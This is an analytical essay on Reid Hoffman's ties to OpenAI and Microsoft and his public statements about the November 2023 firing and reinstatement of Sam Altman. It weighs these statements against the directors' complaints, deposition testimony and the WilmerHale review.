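# Reid Hoffman on the November 2023 OpenAI board crisis

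## Hoffman's place at OpenAI and Microsoft before the firing

Reid Hoffman is an American entrepreneur and investor who co-founded LinkedIn. He was one of the first donors to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and sat on its board until early 2023. He was also on the board of Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's directors announced that they had removed Sam Altman as chief executive. Within five days Altman had the job back, under a changed board. Hoffman had no vote in either decision, but he had served with all four of the directors who fired Altman and had helped bring in Microsoft as an investor. He also had interests in several companies that stood to gain or lose, so both his knowledge and his motives bear on what he later said.

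Hoffman launched LinkedIn in 2003 and joined the venture capital firm Greylock in 2009, according to the Berggruen Institute's profile, *Reid Hoffman*. Microsoft bought LinkedIn, and Hoffman became a Microsoft director in 2017. He left the board in June 2026 to concentrate on an AI drug-discovery startup, according to The Next Web's *Reid Hoffman leaves Microsoft’s board to go ‘founder mode’*.

Hoffman became involved with OpenAI through friends. In Newcomer's *This Kicked Off With a Dinner With Elon Musk Years Ago*, a podcast interview from March 2023, he recalled Musk telling him over dinner to get back into AI, which he had studied as an undergraduate. When Musk and Altman later talked to him about a lab that would not be purely commercial, he agreed to take part if Musk would stop saying "robocalypse". It is unclear when he joined the board. In *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*, Loeber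 used tax filings, archived web pages and LinkedIn profiles to date his arrival to March 2018. The nonprofit's filing for 2018 does not list him, but OpenAI's announcement of March 2019 does.

In 2022, while still an OpenAI director, Hoffman co-founded Inflection AI with Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI lab DeepMind and by then a colleague at Greylock, which incubated the company (Meyer, 2023, *AI is exposing awkward ties on Meta and Microsoft boards*). Inflection built its own large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, and offered a chatbot called Pi. It competed with OpenAI's models and with the Copilot assistants that Microsoft had built on them, but Hoffman kept his seat on Microsoft's board. Charles Elson, a corporate governance scholar, told Meyer that a director cannot compete with the company on whose board he sits. Douglas Chia, another governance specialist,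 described a less strict usual practice, in which the director discloses the conflict and leaves the room when it comes up.

### How a charity's directors came to control the company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. By 2019 its leaders expected to need billions of dollars for expenses including computing power and staff, and they knew of no existing legal structure that would let them raise more capital and still serve the mission. *OpenAI LP* (OpenAI, 2019) describes the "capped-profit" company they created in response. Investors and employees could earn a return up to a fixed limit, and everything above it would go to the nonprofit. For the first round of investors, which included Hoffman's charitable foundation, the limit was 100 times their investment.

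The original nonprofit's board kept control. Investors and employees agreed in writing that the company's duty to OpenAI's charter came first, even if they lost their whole stake. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake at any one time, and those directors could not vote on decisions where investors' interests and the mission might conflict.

Some press accounts from the week of the firing overstate the directors' financial independence from OpenAI. Fortune (2023), which had seen a map of the corporate structure, wrote that nobody on the board could hold a financial interest in the company. That cannot be right for Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and one of the four directors who voted to fire Altman. Heath (2026), in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*, found in the evidence from Musk v. Altman, Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI, that Sutskever had about $4 billion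 in vested equity that November. In its statement on the firing, *OpenAI announces leadership transition* (OpenAI, 2023), the board claimed only that its *independent* directors held no equity, which covers three of the four who voted to fire Altman.

OpenAI's investors could not vote out directors whose decisions they disliked, as shareholders in an ordinary company can. Confino (2023) reports in *OpenAI’s ‘unusual’ board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission* that Microsoft had invested $13 billion but had no board seat, and that its chief executive, Satya Nadella, learned of the firing a minute before the public did. The directors broke no promise to investors by not consulting them. Investors could still threaten to withhold money or computing power, which gave them considerable leverage once the decision was announced.

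### The crisis, 17 to 22 November 2023

- 17 November (Friday): the board announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. The same directors removed Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as chairman, and Brockman quit the company. The four who remained were Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo (head of the question-and-answer site Quora), the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University.
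- 18 and 19 November: the board negotiated over Altman's return, which Murati favoured. On the Sunday it replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch.
- 20 November: Nadella had by now undertaken to hire Altman at Microsoft. More than 700 of roughly 750 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned and brought Altman and Brockman back. Sutskever changed sides.
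- 21 and 22 November: Shear's spell ended and Altman returned as chief executive. Neither Altman nor Brockman got a board seat back, as Tech.co's *New OpenAI Board Confirmed by Sam Altman with One Big Surprise* pointed out. D'Angelo alone kept a seat, now beside Bret Taylor and Larry Summers.

Hoffman declined to comment to Semafor that weekend. His first public remarks on the crisis came on 5 December.

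### Three accounts of why he left

Hoffman gave his own reason for leaving OpenAI's board in a LinkedIn post on Friday 3 March 2023. Greylock was backing startups that paid OpenAI for its technology. Reuters gave the example of Tome, which made a presentation tool. In the passages NECN quoted, Hoffman wondered whether his seat might appear to give some companies an economic advantage. He stressed that the board had been careful about conflicts until then. He wrote that leaving would let him "proactively put to rest any downstream potential issues" for both OpenAI and the Greylock companies he had backed. He called himself OpenAI's "ally", and Altman replied publicly that he looked forward to more collaboration. In the Newcomer interview soon afterwards, Hoffman called the board "a fine one".

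Inflection played a smaller part in the resignation. Meyer reported that the post mentioned Inflection but attributed the resignation to Hoffman's wish to invest in OpenAI's customers, and the quoted passages support that explanation.

The second account came out on 19 November 2023, while Altman's return was still under negotiation. Albergotti (2023), in *Reid Hoffman was privately unhappy about leaving OpenAI’s board*, a report for the news site Semafor, cited "people familiar with the situation" who said that Altman had asked Hoffman to leave and had been adamant about it. One of them added that Hoffman played down his part in Inflection, saying he had set it up largely to help Suleyman. Hoffman's spokeswoman declined to comment and Altman did not respond, so the story rests on an unstated number of unnamed people. The claim about Hoffman's private feelings presumably came from Hoffman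 or from somebody who heard him complain, so it is plausible but may be one side's version.

In January 2026, the court in Musk v. Altman unsealed internal messages that provide better evidence of the quarrel, though not of the exit. In an October 2022 exchange that Heath published, Sutskever wrote that he felt "betrayed" because Hoffman had founded a direct competitor while telling Sutskever that he could not imagine him objecting.

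Altman answered with a list of pros and cons. In Hoffman's favour, Altman wrote that he had supported OpenAI when its survival was threatened and nobody else would. Hoffman had also been instrumental in the first Microsoft deal, had been useful with Microsoft ever since, and was "generally a good board member". Against him, Altman wrote that he was very motivated by status. Altman thought Hoffman cared much more about OpenAI than about Inflection, but that the chance to call himself a co-founder had led him into an "uncareful decision". Altman then turned to whether OpenAI could now ask new investors for a soft promise not to back its competitors.

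These private messages date from about five months before the announcement. They show that Inflection had angered at least one of Hoffman's fellow directors well before he resigned, but they do not show Altman demanding that he leave. If anything, Altman seems more forgiving than Sutskever, who felt wronged and was later one of the four directors who fired Altman. Altman's position may have hardened over the winter, after ChatGPT came out and competition increased. That would make the messages consistent with Semafor's story, but it is a guess.

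Toner testified in her deposition that the board discussed conflicts of interest several times between the summer of 2022 and April 2023, because many directors and candidates had ties to AI companies. The board decided that a director could not be closely involved with a company that was training its own advanced language models to compete with OpenAI's. She mentioned this rule to explain why she was surprised in April 2023 when Altman proposed that D'Angelo step down over Poe, a Quora product that gave users access to chatbots built on other companies' models. Quora was not training models of that kind, so in her view the rule did not exclude D'Angelo.

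By the same test, Greylock's stakes in companies like Tome, which bought OpenAI's technology, would not have disqualified Hoffman, but co-founding Inflection almost certainly would have. His public explanation nevertheless put the Greylock investments first and Inflection second.

Toner did not name Hoffman in the published testimony, and her dates don't establish whether the directors set the rule before he resigned or partly because of his case. She also described the rule to argue that the move against D'Angelo was a pretext, which gave her some reason to make the rule sound clearer than it was. Still, there was a precedent in Holden Karnofsky, who ran the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and had left the board in 2021 because his wife was helping to found Anthropic, another developer of large models.

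All three accounts attribute the departure to Hoffman's other business interests. None mentions a dispute over safety or Altman's honesty, the kind of complaint the directors would make in November. None treats his Microsoft seat as the problem either, and Altman counted his help with Microsoft as a merit. The accounts differ on which interest was decisive and who made the decision. The messages and Toner's testimony suggest that the decisive interest was Inflection. Only Semafor's sources say that Altman insisted on the departure. Hoffman's post could still be true if they are right, since a director whom the chief executive has asked to leave can still resign and give the most graceful of several true reasons.

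### From nine directors to six

Hoffman was the first of three directors to leave OpenAI's board in 2023. Shivon Zilis, an executive at Musk's company Neuralink, resigned on 23 March. Will Hurd, a former Republican congressman, left on 13 July to run for president. According to Loeber, the departures reduced the board from nine members to six: Altman, Brockman, Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner.

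Nobody filled the empty seats. Toner testified that Altman delayed adding an expert on AI safety and generally proposed people with commercial startup backgrounds instead. Albergotti's sources said that Altman had been trying to add directors. Both accounts could be true if each side blocked the other's candidates.

Albergotti suggested that Hoffman might have had the stature to stop the firing if he had stayed on the board. Loeber had written much the same a day earlier, and thought the firing would have been less likely if even one of the three departed directors had still been there. Both men were speculating, and they worded their claims cautiously.

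If a simple majority of sitting directors could remove the chief executive, Hoffman's vote alone would not have blocked Altman's firing. Adding Hoffman would have brought the board to seven members, and the four who fired Altman would still have been a majority. Blocking them would have taken Hoffman and one more additional director, because four votes out of eight is not a majority.

To stop the firing, Hoffman would have had to change a director's mind, and Sutskever's could be changed. Sutskever reversed himself within three days, and later testified that he did so because he thought OpenAI would otherwise be destroyed. Hoffman knew Microsoft and the investors well enough to have warned him of that before the vote, and the motion would have failed if one supporter had changed sides. But the four directors who voted to remove Altman acted without telling Brockman, the board's chairman,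 and they could have kept their plan from Hoffman too.

The conjecture also depends on Hoffman staying on the board and siding with Altman. To stay, he would have had to give up Inflection, or the other directors would have had to waive the bar that Toner described. As a director, he would have been entitled to see whatever evidence the other four had, and he might have voted with them.

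## Hoffman's case for Altman's return

Hoffman first spoke in public about the crisis on 5 December 2023, about two weeks after Altman's reinstatement, at WIRED's LiveWIRED conference in San Francisco. IBTimes UK's *Former OpenAI Director Says He Is Still Unsure Why The Board Fired* reports that the board's announcement had puzzled him when he read it. Eighteen days later, he told the audience "I still don't think we fully know" why the board fired Altman. But he thought "we're in a much better place in the world" with Altman back in charge, and called him "very competent". He had been in touch with Altman but said he had not spoken to any of the directors.

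So Hoffman had heard directly from only one side. The four former colleagues who had fired Altman could have told him what he said he didn't know. He may have had good reasons not to call them, since he was a director of Microsoft, which had just tried to hire Altman, and the four might have refused to talk.

Hoffman's uncertainty was fair at the time. Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, had told staff that the firing was not a response to malfeasance or to anything in the company's financial, business, safety or security practices. Journalists had reported several possible causes, none of which the board had confirmed: Altman's fundraising for a chip venture, Sutskever's worries about risk, a technical advance called Q*, and a quarrel between Altman and Toner.

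### Competence, candour and the missing reasons

A few remarks on a stage are not a worked-out argument. But they become one once the employees' letter is added, which was the most striking support that Altman had:

1. Altman is very good at running OpenAI.
2. Nearly all of its employees wanted him back.
3. The board gave no reason strong enough to outweigh this.
4. So the world is better off with Altman as chief executive.

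Hoffman asserted the first claim and the conclusion outright, but his statement about the board's reasons is weaker than the argument needs. "We don't fully know why they did it" could be true even if the board had an excellent reason.

Whether Altman's return was "better" also depends on the alternative. By 20 November the realistic alternative was an OpenAI that had lost most of its staff, many of them to Microsoft. Someone could prefer Altman's return to that and still think the board had been right to distrust him. Sutskever, who changed sides to save the company, fits this pattern. Hoffman's remark is easy to defend if he meant that reinstatement was better than a collapse, but much harder to defend as a verdict on whether Altman should have had the job on 16 November.

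Few people disputed Altman's ability. *OpenAI Part 5*, an episode of Bloomberg's podcast *Foundering*, noted that investors were valuing OpenAI at $86 billion that month (Huet, 2024). Hoffman had watched Altman from the boardroom for about five years. Even the senior colleagues who doubted Altman were worried about something other than his ability to build a company. Murati told staff in 2023 that she was not "comfortable about Sam leading us to AGI" (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people in all areas), and Sutskever did not want Altman's "finger on the button". Fortune (2025) took both remarks from the journalist Karen Hao's reporting.

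The board said that Altman had not been consistently candid with it. It did not call him incompetent, and competence does not answer its complaint. Directors who don't work at a company learn much of what they know about it from the chief executive. If they can't rely on what he tells them, his skill makes their position worse, because he will be better at getting his way. Huet reported that the four directors planned the firing in secret because they suspected Altman would outmanoeuvre them if he found out.

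Altman's competence might still justify his return if his lapses were small. Many boards tolerate a difficult founder, and these directors could have decided to accept some evasiveness from a leader they could not replace. But that decision would require knowing how serious the lapses were, and Hoffman had just said he didn't know.

At a company meeting in 2019, soon after Hoffman joined OpenAI's board, Altman brought him on stage and asked what he would do if Altman was not doing his job. No chief executive had ever asked Hoffman that in front of the whole company. In Huet's episode, Hoffman recalls answering that he would help. When Altman asked what he would do if that didn't work, Hoffman said, "I fire you".

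By that standard, the question in 2023 was whether being honest with the board was part of Altman's job. At OpenAI it surely was, because the nonprofit board existed to hold the company to its mission when investors and staff might prefer something else. Hoffman told Elad Gil, in *Board and CEO transitions and other governance issues*, that a board has "in-depth control" over a company's future. He also saw some truth in the view that a board's only responsibility is to hire, fire and pay the chief executive. A board needs accurate information to do either job well.

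The strongest argument against the directors is that they kept their reasons from OpenAI's own executives as well as from the press. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, Murati and other executives at one point gave the directors thirty minutes to explain themselves or resign, or the whole executive team would quit. The directors remained reluctant to explain. OpenAI depended on a few hundred people who were hard to replace, and the board barely tried to persuade any of them that it was right to remove a popular chief executive.

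Still, a board can withhold a good reason. Murati had told directors of her doubts about Altman, and she, Toner and Sutskever had been documenting his conduct. If the evidence came from people who worked for Altman, publishing it would have exposed them, and Toner later said that staff were afraid of retaliation. So on 5 December, only a small circle of people could say whether the board's reasons were sufficient. That supports suspending judgment about the firing. Hoffman roughly did so when he talked about the reasons for it, but not when he talked about Altman.

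### What the employees' letter shows

Employees drafted the letter at around 1:30 on Monday morning, by Huet's account. Feeling inside the company had already turned, and hardly anyone had come to an all-staff meeting Sutskever called on Sunday. In the letter, the employees mainly criticised the board, arguing that the way the directors had fired Altman, and their failure to explain it properly, proved them unfit to oversee OpenAI. Hundreds of people signed within hours.

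Employees had reasons to sign besides admiration for Altman. OpenAI had been organising a sale that would let them cash in some of their shares, and some investors were saying they might pull out if he didn't return. One of Huet's colleagues described staff who had been about to become millionaires and now stood to lose the house or early retirement they had planned. Microsoft had offered a job to any employee who wanted to leave, so threatening to resign was much less risky than usual. Another possible destination was "Phoenix", a backup company that Altman's allies designed at his house the morning after the firing, which Brockman later described in an interview with Farnam Street. Once most employees had signed, those who hadn't were also conspicuous.

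The number of signatures is therefore limited evidence that Altman was fit for the job. A signature supports that conclusion only if employees would have been noticeably less likely to sign had he been unfit. Most had reason to sign either way, because the share sale was at risk, jobs were available at Microsoft and almost all their colleagues were signing. The 700 signatures also weren't independent judgments, since employees could see who had already signed and were posting the same slogan on social media.

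Murati and Sutskever had both helped build the case against Altman, yet both signed the employee letter. It is very unlikely that they thought the complaints about his conduct were baseless when they signed.

Despite the employees' financial stake, their letter is still decent evidence for Hoffman's claim about Altman's competence. Employees whose savings depend on a company have a strong reason to think hard about who will run it well, and these employees had seen Altman at work. The letter is poor evidence about his candour, because few of them had seen how he dealt with the board. Some of the feeling was plainly real, too. Rachel Metz, who covered the crisis for Bloomberg, thought the support looked organic and sincere. Anna Makanju, an OpenAI executive, insisted at Davos in January 2024 that employees had wanted Altman back and that outside forces had not orchestrated his return.

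The letter was most informative about what would happen next. Bret Taylor, who became the board's chair, had taken calls from Altman and the outgoing directors because both sides trusted him to mediate. He later told Hoffman, in Masters of Scale's *Your business can’t wait until AI is perfect*, that for a time he had been "pretty concerned it might all fall apart". That danger is a strong argument for reinstating Altman, and it would be just as strong if every complaint about him were true.

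The unity did not last in every part of the company. By June 2024 most employees seemed content under the new board, according to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, but Sutskever had quit. So had Jan Leike, who led the "superalignment" team working on controlling AI more capable than people, and several others who worked on safety. They were a small fraction of the people who had signed, but their work depended most directly on whether the company's leaders took its safety promises seriously.

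### Steering AI rather than stopping it

Hoffman's confidence in Altman fits what he has long said about AI. A week after LiveWIRED, he told another audience not to "fumble the future" by overthinking the risks. In *Reid Hoffman, the cofounder of LinkedIn, says not to 'fumble the future'*, Sternlicht (2023) summarised his view that these risks are speed bumps on the way to something transformative. In an interview with Fortune (2025), Hoffman predicted that people would build the technology well and could then "steer it to even better ways".

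He gave the fullest version to the podcaster Harry Stebbings in June 2024, in 20VC's *Reid Hoffman on Foundation Models*. When Stebbings asked whether people dramatically overestimate the concerns about AI, Hoffman said yes. He argued that AI is a "human amplifier" that amplifies bad people as well as good ones, so he worried much less about robots than about Vladimir Putin equipped with AI. He thought the "science fiction side" deserved some attention, but less. He was not against oversight, and praised the White House's executive order on AI and Britain's AI Safety Institute.

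These views could easily lead someone to want Altman back, although the connection is an inference. If AI will be built whatever any one board decides, removing a capable chief executive doesn't stop it. Removing Altman in November 2023 might only have moved OpenAI's researchers to Microsoft, where the nonprofit board would have had no say over them. The choice is then about who should direct AI's development, and skill at building companies counts heavily in that choice. Someone who thinks the speed of development is itself the danger would weigh the same skill differently, since a very competent chief executive would reach dangerous systems sooner.

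The board's stated complaint about Altman's candor does not depend on who is right about how fast to develop AI. Steering requires accurate information about where the company is and what it is about to do, so someone who prefers steering has at least as much reason as someone who prefers pausing to care whether the chief executive tells the board the truth.

### What he said after the directors spoke

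In January 2024, Hoffman discussed Altman and the crisis for about fourteen minutes on the writer Robert Wright's podcast. In *Techno-Optimism vs. Techno-Pessimism*, Wright (2024) billed the episode as a partly behind-the-scenes view. More than four months later, Toner publicly accused Altman of lying to the board. By the time Fortune (2024) covered her comments on 29 May, she and McCauley had also argued in the Economist that no AI company could be trusted to regulate itself.

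Two interviews with Hoffman came out in the month that followed. On 20VC, Stebbings asked him what he had learned on OpenAI's board with Altman and what he thought of recent bad news about the company. The actress Scarlett Johansson had complained that a ChatGPT voice sounded like hers after she had refused to lend it, the superalignment team was leaving, and OpenAI's exit agreements had put departing employees' vested equity at risk. According to a machine-written summary of the interview, which is weaker evidence than a transcript, Hoffman thought the board had too much expertise in AI safety and too little experience running fast-growing companies. He also thought chaotic weeks were normal at companies growing that fast.

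That is a reasonable explanation for a clumsy product launch, but it explains less about the exit agreements, which were written company documents rather than the product of one bad week. Altman wrote that the clawback provision should never have been in them, and that he had not known about it but should have.

Hoffman was blunter in Huet's episode, released on 27 June. He said three of the four directors who fired Altman had never really had experience on other boards. He also said they had left out Brockman, presumably because they knew he would disagree, whereas "basic board competence" means wanting to hear the disagreement. Huet pointed out that some of the directors had served on other boards. When the programme asked Hoffman to clarify, he narrowed the claim to the boards of fast-growing technology companies.

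Like Hoffman, Fortune (2023) thought the board too inexperienced. Its article on the Monday of the crisis also called the board small and listed Hoffman among the prominent members it had lost. His point about Brockman also has some merit, since the directors gave up the chance to hear the best defence of Altman before they voted. But all four directors were already on the board in March 2023, when Hoffman called it "a fine one". Either their inexperience did not trouble him then or he was being polite about colleagues he had just left.

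Neither interview shows that the directors' account changed Hoffman's mind. If anything, he had moved from saying that nobody fully knew the reasons to blaming the directors who had them. He may have said some of this before Toner's interview, because the broadcast dates don't establish when he was recorded. But his criticism in Huet's episode was about how the directors had reached their decision. Inviting Brockman would have made the meeting fairer, but it would not have shown whether Altman had misled the board.

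When Hoffman interviewed Taylor for Masters of Scale, he described Altman's firing and return in a few neutral sentences. He told listeners that Taylor was a longtime friend and that he had invested in Taylor's startup, Sierra. He asked about OpenAI's safety and security committee, but not about the complaints against Altman.

By June 2026 Hoffman was an investor in both OpenAI and its rival Anthropic. In Pioneers of AI's *Reid Hoffman says the AI race is not a cage match*, he discussed the two companies' plans to go public and saw plenty of room for both to succeed. Neither he nor his interviewer, Rana el Kaliouby, mentioned Altman or the firing, but the subject was stock-market listings, and an omission from one interview means little. He criticised the US government for forcing Anthropic to withdraw two models over security concerns. He agreed that governments should sometimes step in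 against serious threats such as bioterrorism. But he objected that officials had hit one company "with a stick" without justifying it, a grievance much like the one OpenAI's employees had against the board in 2023.

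## The directors' case for the firing, and how far it answers Hoffman

Hoffman mostly criticised how the directors fired Altman. Their defence starts with the nonprofit board's purpose. In May 2024, in The TED AI Show's *What really went down at OpenAI and the future of regulation* (2024), Toner argued that the board existed to put OpenAI's public mission ahead of profits and investors. She said Altman had made that very hard for years by withholding information, misrepresenting what was happening at the company and sometimes lying outright.

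Toner admitted that Altman could find an innocent-sounding explanation for every incident, and she did not claim that any single lie was bad enough to end his career. But after years of such incidents, all four directors who fired him had stopped believing what he told them. She called that completely unworkable for a board whose job was independent oversight.

Toner said the board had been trying to fix the problem with better procedures. Then, mostly in October 2023, two executives told the directors about a toxic atmosphere and "psychological abuse", said Altman would not change, and sent screenshots. Toner said in her testimony for Musk v. Altman that Murati's and Sutskever's concerns had materially advanced the board's own (Field, 2026, *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*).

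This largely answers Hoffman's remark in December 2023 that nobody fully knew why the board had acted. In *Helen Toner*, a 2025 interview on The Cognitive Revolution, Toner also dismissed as "totally false" a rumour from that time that Q* had prompted the firing. She was still under a duty of confidentiality, but said she was not holding back any darker secret.

### Six incidents and the replies to them

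McCauley confirmed six specific complaints in the part of her deposition that Heath published. A lawyer described each incident and she mostly just agreed, so the wording is largely the lawyer's.

1. Altman dragged his feet over adding an AI safety expert to the board. OpenAI had considered four: Dan Hendrycks, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt and Ajeya Cotra. Toner testified that Altman contributed significantly to the deadlock.
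2. He said that OpenAI's safety board, which reviewed models before release, had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. The implication was that it had not approved them all.
3. He did not disclose that a test of GPT-4 had gone out in India without a safety board review.
4. He did not tell the directors about ChatGPT before its release.
5. He misrepresented McCauley as having said that Toner should obviously leave the board.
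6. He said that the legal department had told him GPT-4 Turbo, a later model, did not need a safety board review. This was untrue, according to the directors.

Taylor and Summers, who joined the board when Altman returned, gave the most specific reply. They wrote in the Economist that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project, built on a model that had already been available for more than eight months. A reader quoted their reply at length in a comment on Zvi Mowshowitz's (2024) blog post *OpenAI Helen Toner Speaks*. Mowshowitz sided with Toner overall, but thought that the ChatGPT lapse would not have been a very big deal on its own.

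However, Zilis also testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about the release, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). She was not one of the four who fired Altman, but she is hardly neutral, since she works for Musk and has four children with him. Hoffman was still a director when ChatGPT came out, so he could confirm or deny this complaint firsthand.

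The quarrel over Toner began with a research paper she co-wrote, which seemed more favourable to Anthropic than to OpenAI. Sutskever thought it close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish, and at one point he supported removing her or asking her to leave, as he testified in October 2025 (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*). Altman therefore had at least one director's support, but the complaint is that he also claimed the support of another who had not given it. In March 2024 he apologised for a dispute with a former director that he could have handled "with more grace and care", according to Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *OpenAI has ‘full confidence’ in CEO Sam Altman after investigation*. He was apologising for his manner and did not admit to lying.

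Futurism's *Under Oath* reported Murati's testimony that Altman had wrongly told her the legal team had cleared GPT-4 Turbo to skip the safety board. Sutskever included this episode in his 52-page memo for the independent directors, but he had not spoken to Jason Kwon, the executive whose legal opinion was in question, and did not know whether the model had gone through the review.

Altman's other replies have been general. In May 2026 he testified, "I was not trying to deceive the Board," and expressed regret for what he called misunderstandings (KTVU, *Live updates*). Under cross-examination he refused to concede that the old board had fired him for lying, and attributed the firing to miscommunication and a breakdown in trust (The Mendocino Voice (2026)).

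The six incidents weren't independent, which makes it harder to rule out that all of them were miscommunication. If they had been independent, and each had an even chance of being an honest mistake, the chance that all six were honest would be less than 2 percent. But directors who already distrusted Altman would read the next ambiguous event as another deception, and much of the written evidence came from one person. Sutskever testified that he got most or all of his screenshots from Murati. He also relied on her for a claim that Y Combinator, the startup investor Altman used to run, had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. She had heard it from Lightcap, and Sutskever never checked with Lightcap. Toner later said publicly that Y Combinator had fired Altman, which its co-founder Paul Graham denies.

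The complaints that don't depend on Murati are therefore the most useful. McCauley knows whether she said Toner should leave, and the directors know whether anyone told them about ChatGPT.

### Who chose the overseers

Some of the directors' other first-hand complaints were about Altman's attempts to shape the board that supervised him. In April 2023 he proposed that D'Angelo step down over Poe. When Toner objected, Brockman said instead that D'Angelo's dual role as customer and director was making communication difficult inside OpenAI. Toner persuaded Altman to discuss it with D'Angelo first. She later learned that Altman had either not spoken to D'Angelo or only complained that Poe used a competitor's models. She concluded that Altman and Brockman wanted an excuse to remove a director who had become more active since seeing GPT-4 in the summer of 2022.

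The change in reasons supports her reading but doesn't prove it. A director who also buys the company's product can cause real trouble, and a chief executive might raise the issue clumsily without plotting anything.

Toner also testified that Altman had suggested giving several hundred thousand dollars to Will Hurd's campaign while expecting Hurd to return to the board. Altman dropped the idea after she, McCauley and D'Angelo objected. D'Angelo had separately heard at a dinner with investors and founders that people were worried about conflicts of interest in OpenAI's startup fund. When he asked about it, the board found out that the fund was owned by Altman, who was supposedly an independent director with no financial interest in OpenAI.

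These episodes bear more directly on Hoffman's case than the ones about product launches. A chief executive can forget to mention a launch because he is busy, but being busy does not as easily explain a false report of one director's opinion that would help remove another. A board that did nothing about this could soon have lost the ability to fire him.

### What the law firm found

On 8 December 2023, three days after Hoffman's LiveWIRED remarks, OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the firing. The firm interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI released a summary of the findings but not the report itself.

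WilmerHale found that the directors' public statement on the day of the firing accurately gave their decision and reasons. The firm attributed the firing to a loss of trust in Altman, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. It found that the directors acted within their broad discretion and did not expect to destabilise the company. Taylor added that they acted in good faith, according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024). But WilmerHale also found that they moved fast, without warning key stakeholders, holding a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

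That last phrase means only that the board was not obliged to fire Altman. The board could still have been right to fire him, since directors may remove a chief executive over conduct that other directors would tolerate. One reader of Mowshowitz's post argued that lying to a board would mandate removal, so WilmerHale must have found no evidence of lies. This is possible, but the summary contains no finding on whether Altman lied.

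The finding about product safety is compatible with McCauley's list, even though half the items on the list involve safety reviews. The directors could have thought every model was safe and still objected that Altman was misinforming them about the reviews.

Taylor and Summers chaired the committee that oversaw the review. McCauley testified that Altman had proposed Taylor as a director before the firing, and that, as best she could recall, Taylor had mentioned his long acquaintance with Altman as a possible concern. This is a good reason to want WilmerHale's full report, though it doesn't make the findings wrong. In the Economist, Taylor and Summers wrote that Altman had been "highly forthcoming" in six months of almost daily contact. That is weak evidence about how open he was in 2023, because a chief executive who has just survived being fired for a lack of candour has a strong reason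 to be open with the next board.

The fact that D'Angelo stayed on the board is better evidence for Altman. D'Angelo was one of the four directors who fired Altman, and he was still on the board in March 2024, when Taylor announced its unanimous conclusion that Altman was the right leader.

### Too little reason, or too little explanation?

Sutskever unexpectedly supports Hoffman on the board's experience. In his deposition, Sutskever called the process "rushed" and said this was because the board was inexperienced in board matters. He also said he had learned the critical importance of first-hand knowledge. Yet he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026).

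Mowshowitz reported that Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI employee, thought the directors meant well and that firing Altman was a mistake, though not an unreasonable one. Achiam argued that once they had fired Altman, they owed everyone affected a clear and convincing explanation.

David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, was harder on Altman. He testified that a nonprofit's board cannot accept a chief executive who releases a model without a safety review and falsely says that none was needed, even if the model turns out to be safe. But Musk's lawyers were paying Schizer $1,500 an hour, and Piedmont Exedra noted that he was asked to assume the facts they gave him were true.

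The directors explained themselves to at least one executive. At about 2:30 on the Monday morning, Murati texted Altman that they had walked her through "all the reasons" why he couldn't be chief executive. But she testified that she had pressed them for a fuller justification. Toner said Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow, without realising that "she was the wind". She complained that Murati wanted the board to legitimise the decision, when Murati could have helped to do so herself by telling her team how much her own evidence had contributed to it.

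This is a fair criticism of Murati, but it only partly excuses the board. The directors had planned to make her interim chief executive. They should have found out beforehand whether she would defend the decision in public, because without her they had almost nobody inside the company who could.

On the evidence now public, the directors had good grounds for distrusting Altman, but they had not tested all of them before acting, and they explained them badly. Hoffman is right to criticize the process, but he has not shown that a better one would have kept Altman in his job.

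### Was collapse the only alternative?

Sutskever withdrew his support for the firing because he thought OpenAI "would be destroyed". Murati testified that the company was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart", and she wanted Altman to remain chief executive. The Next Web's *Mira Murati resurfaces after 18 months with a warning about AI governance* reports that in June 2026 she said OpenAI would have "imploded" without her own involvement during the crisis. Their accounts are strong evidence for Hoffman's view that the world was better off after the reinstatement, because neither had much faith in Altman.

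Murati's doubts about Altman went back to at least September 2022, when she complained of constant panic and shifting priorities in a document apparently shared with him. She also asked him to bring his concerns about her work to her instead of letting her hear them from others. She testified that he would say one thing to one person and the opposite to another, and that he was at times deceptive. But she called her concerns "completely management related". When the journalist Emily Chang asked her in June 2026 whether she still trusted Altman, she avoided the question.

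Toner disputed that employees had only two options. She said they heard early on that either Altman would return at once, with no accountability and a board of his choosing, or the company would be destroyed. The eventual settlement matched neither outcome. Altman didn't get his board seat back immediately, and he had to accept an investigation. But he did get something important. He testified that one of his conditions for returning was that the old board leave and a new one come in that "would work with me".

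The prediction of collapse was also somewhat circular. OpenAI was in danger because its staff were threatening to leave, and Murati was the first to sign the letter that made the threat. Sutskever signed it too. Their forecasts may well have been correct by then, but partly because of their own actions. If both had stood by the firing on the Friday night, more employees might have waited to hear the evidence, though they might have followed Altman anyway, since Microsoft was offering them jobs.

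By Monday 20 November, OpenAI was in real danger of collapse, but several people who could have made a different outcome possible chose not to try.

### Can employees overrule a board with a mission?

During the crisis, OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner answering, in even more direct words, that it could be consistent. He could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but at that moment his own answer was "definitely" no.

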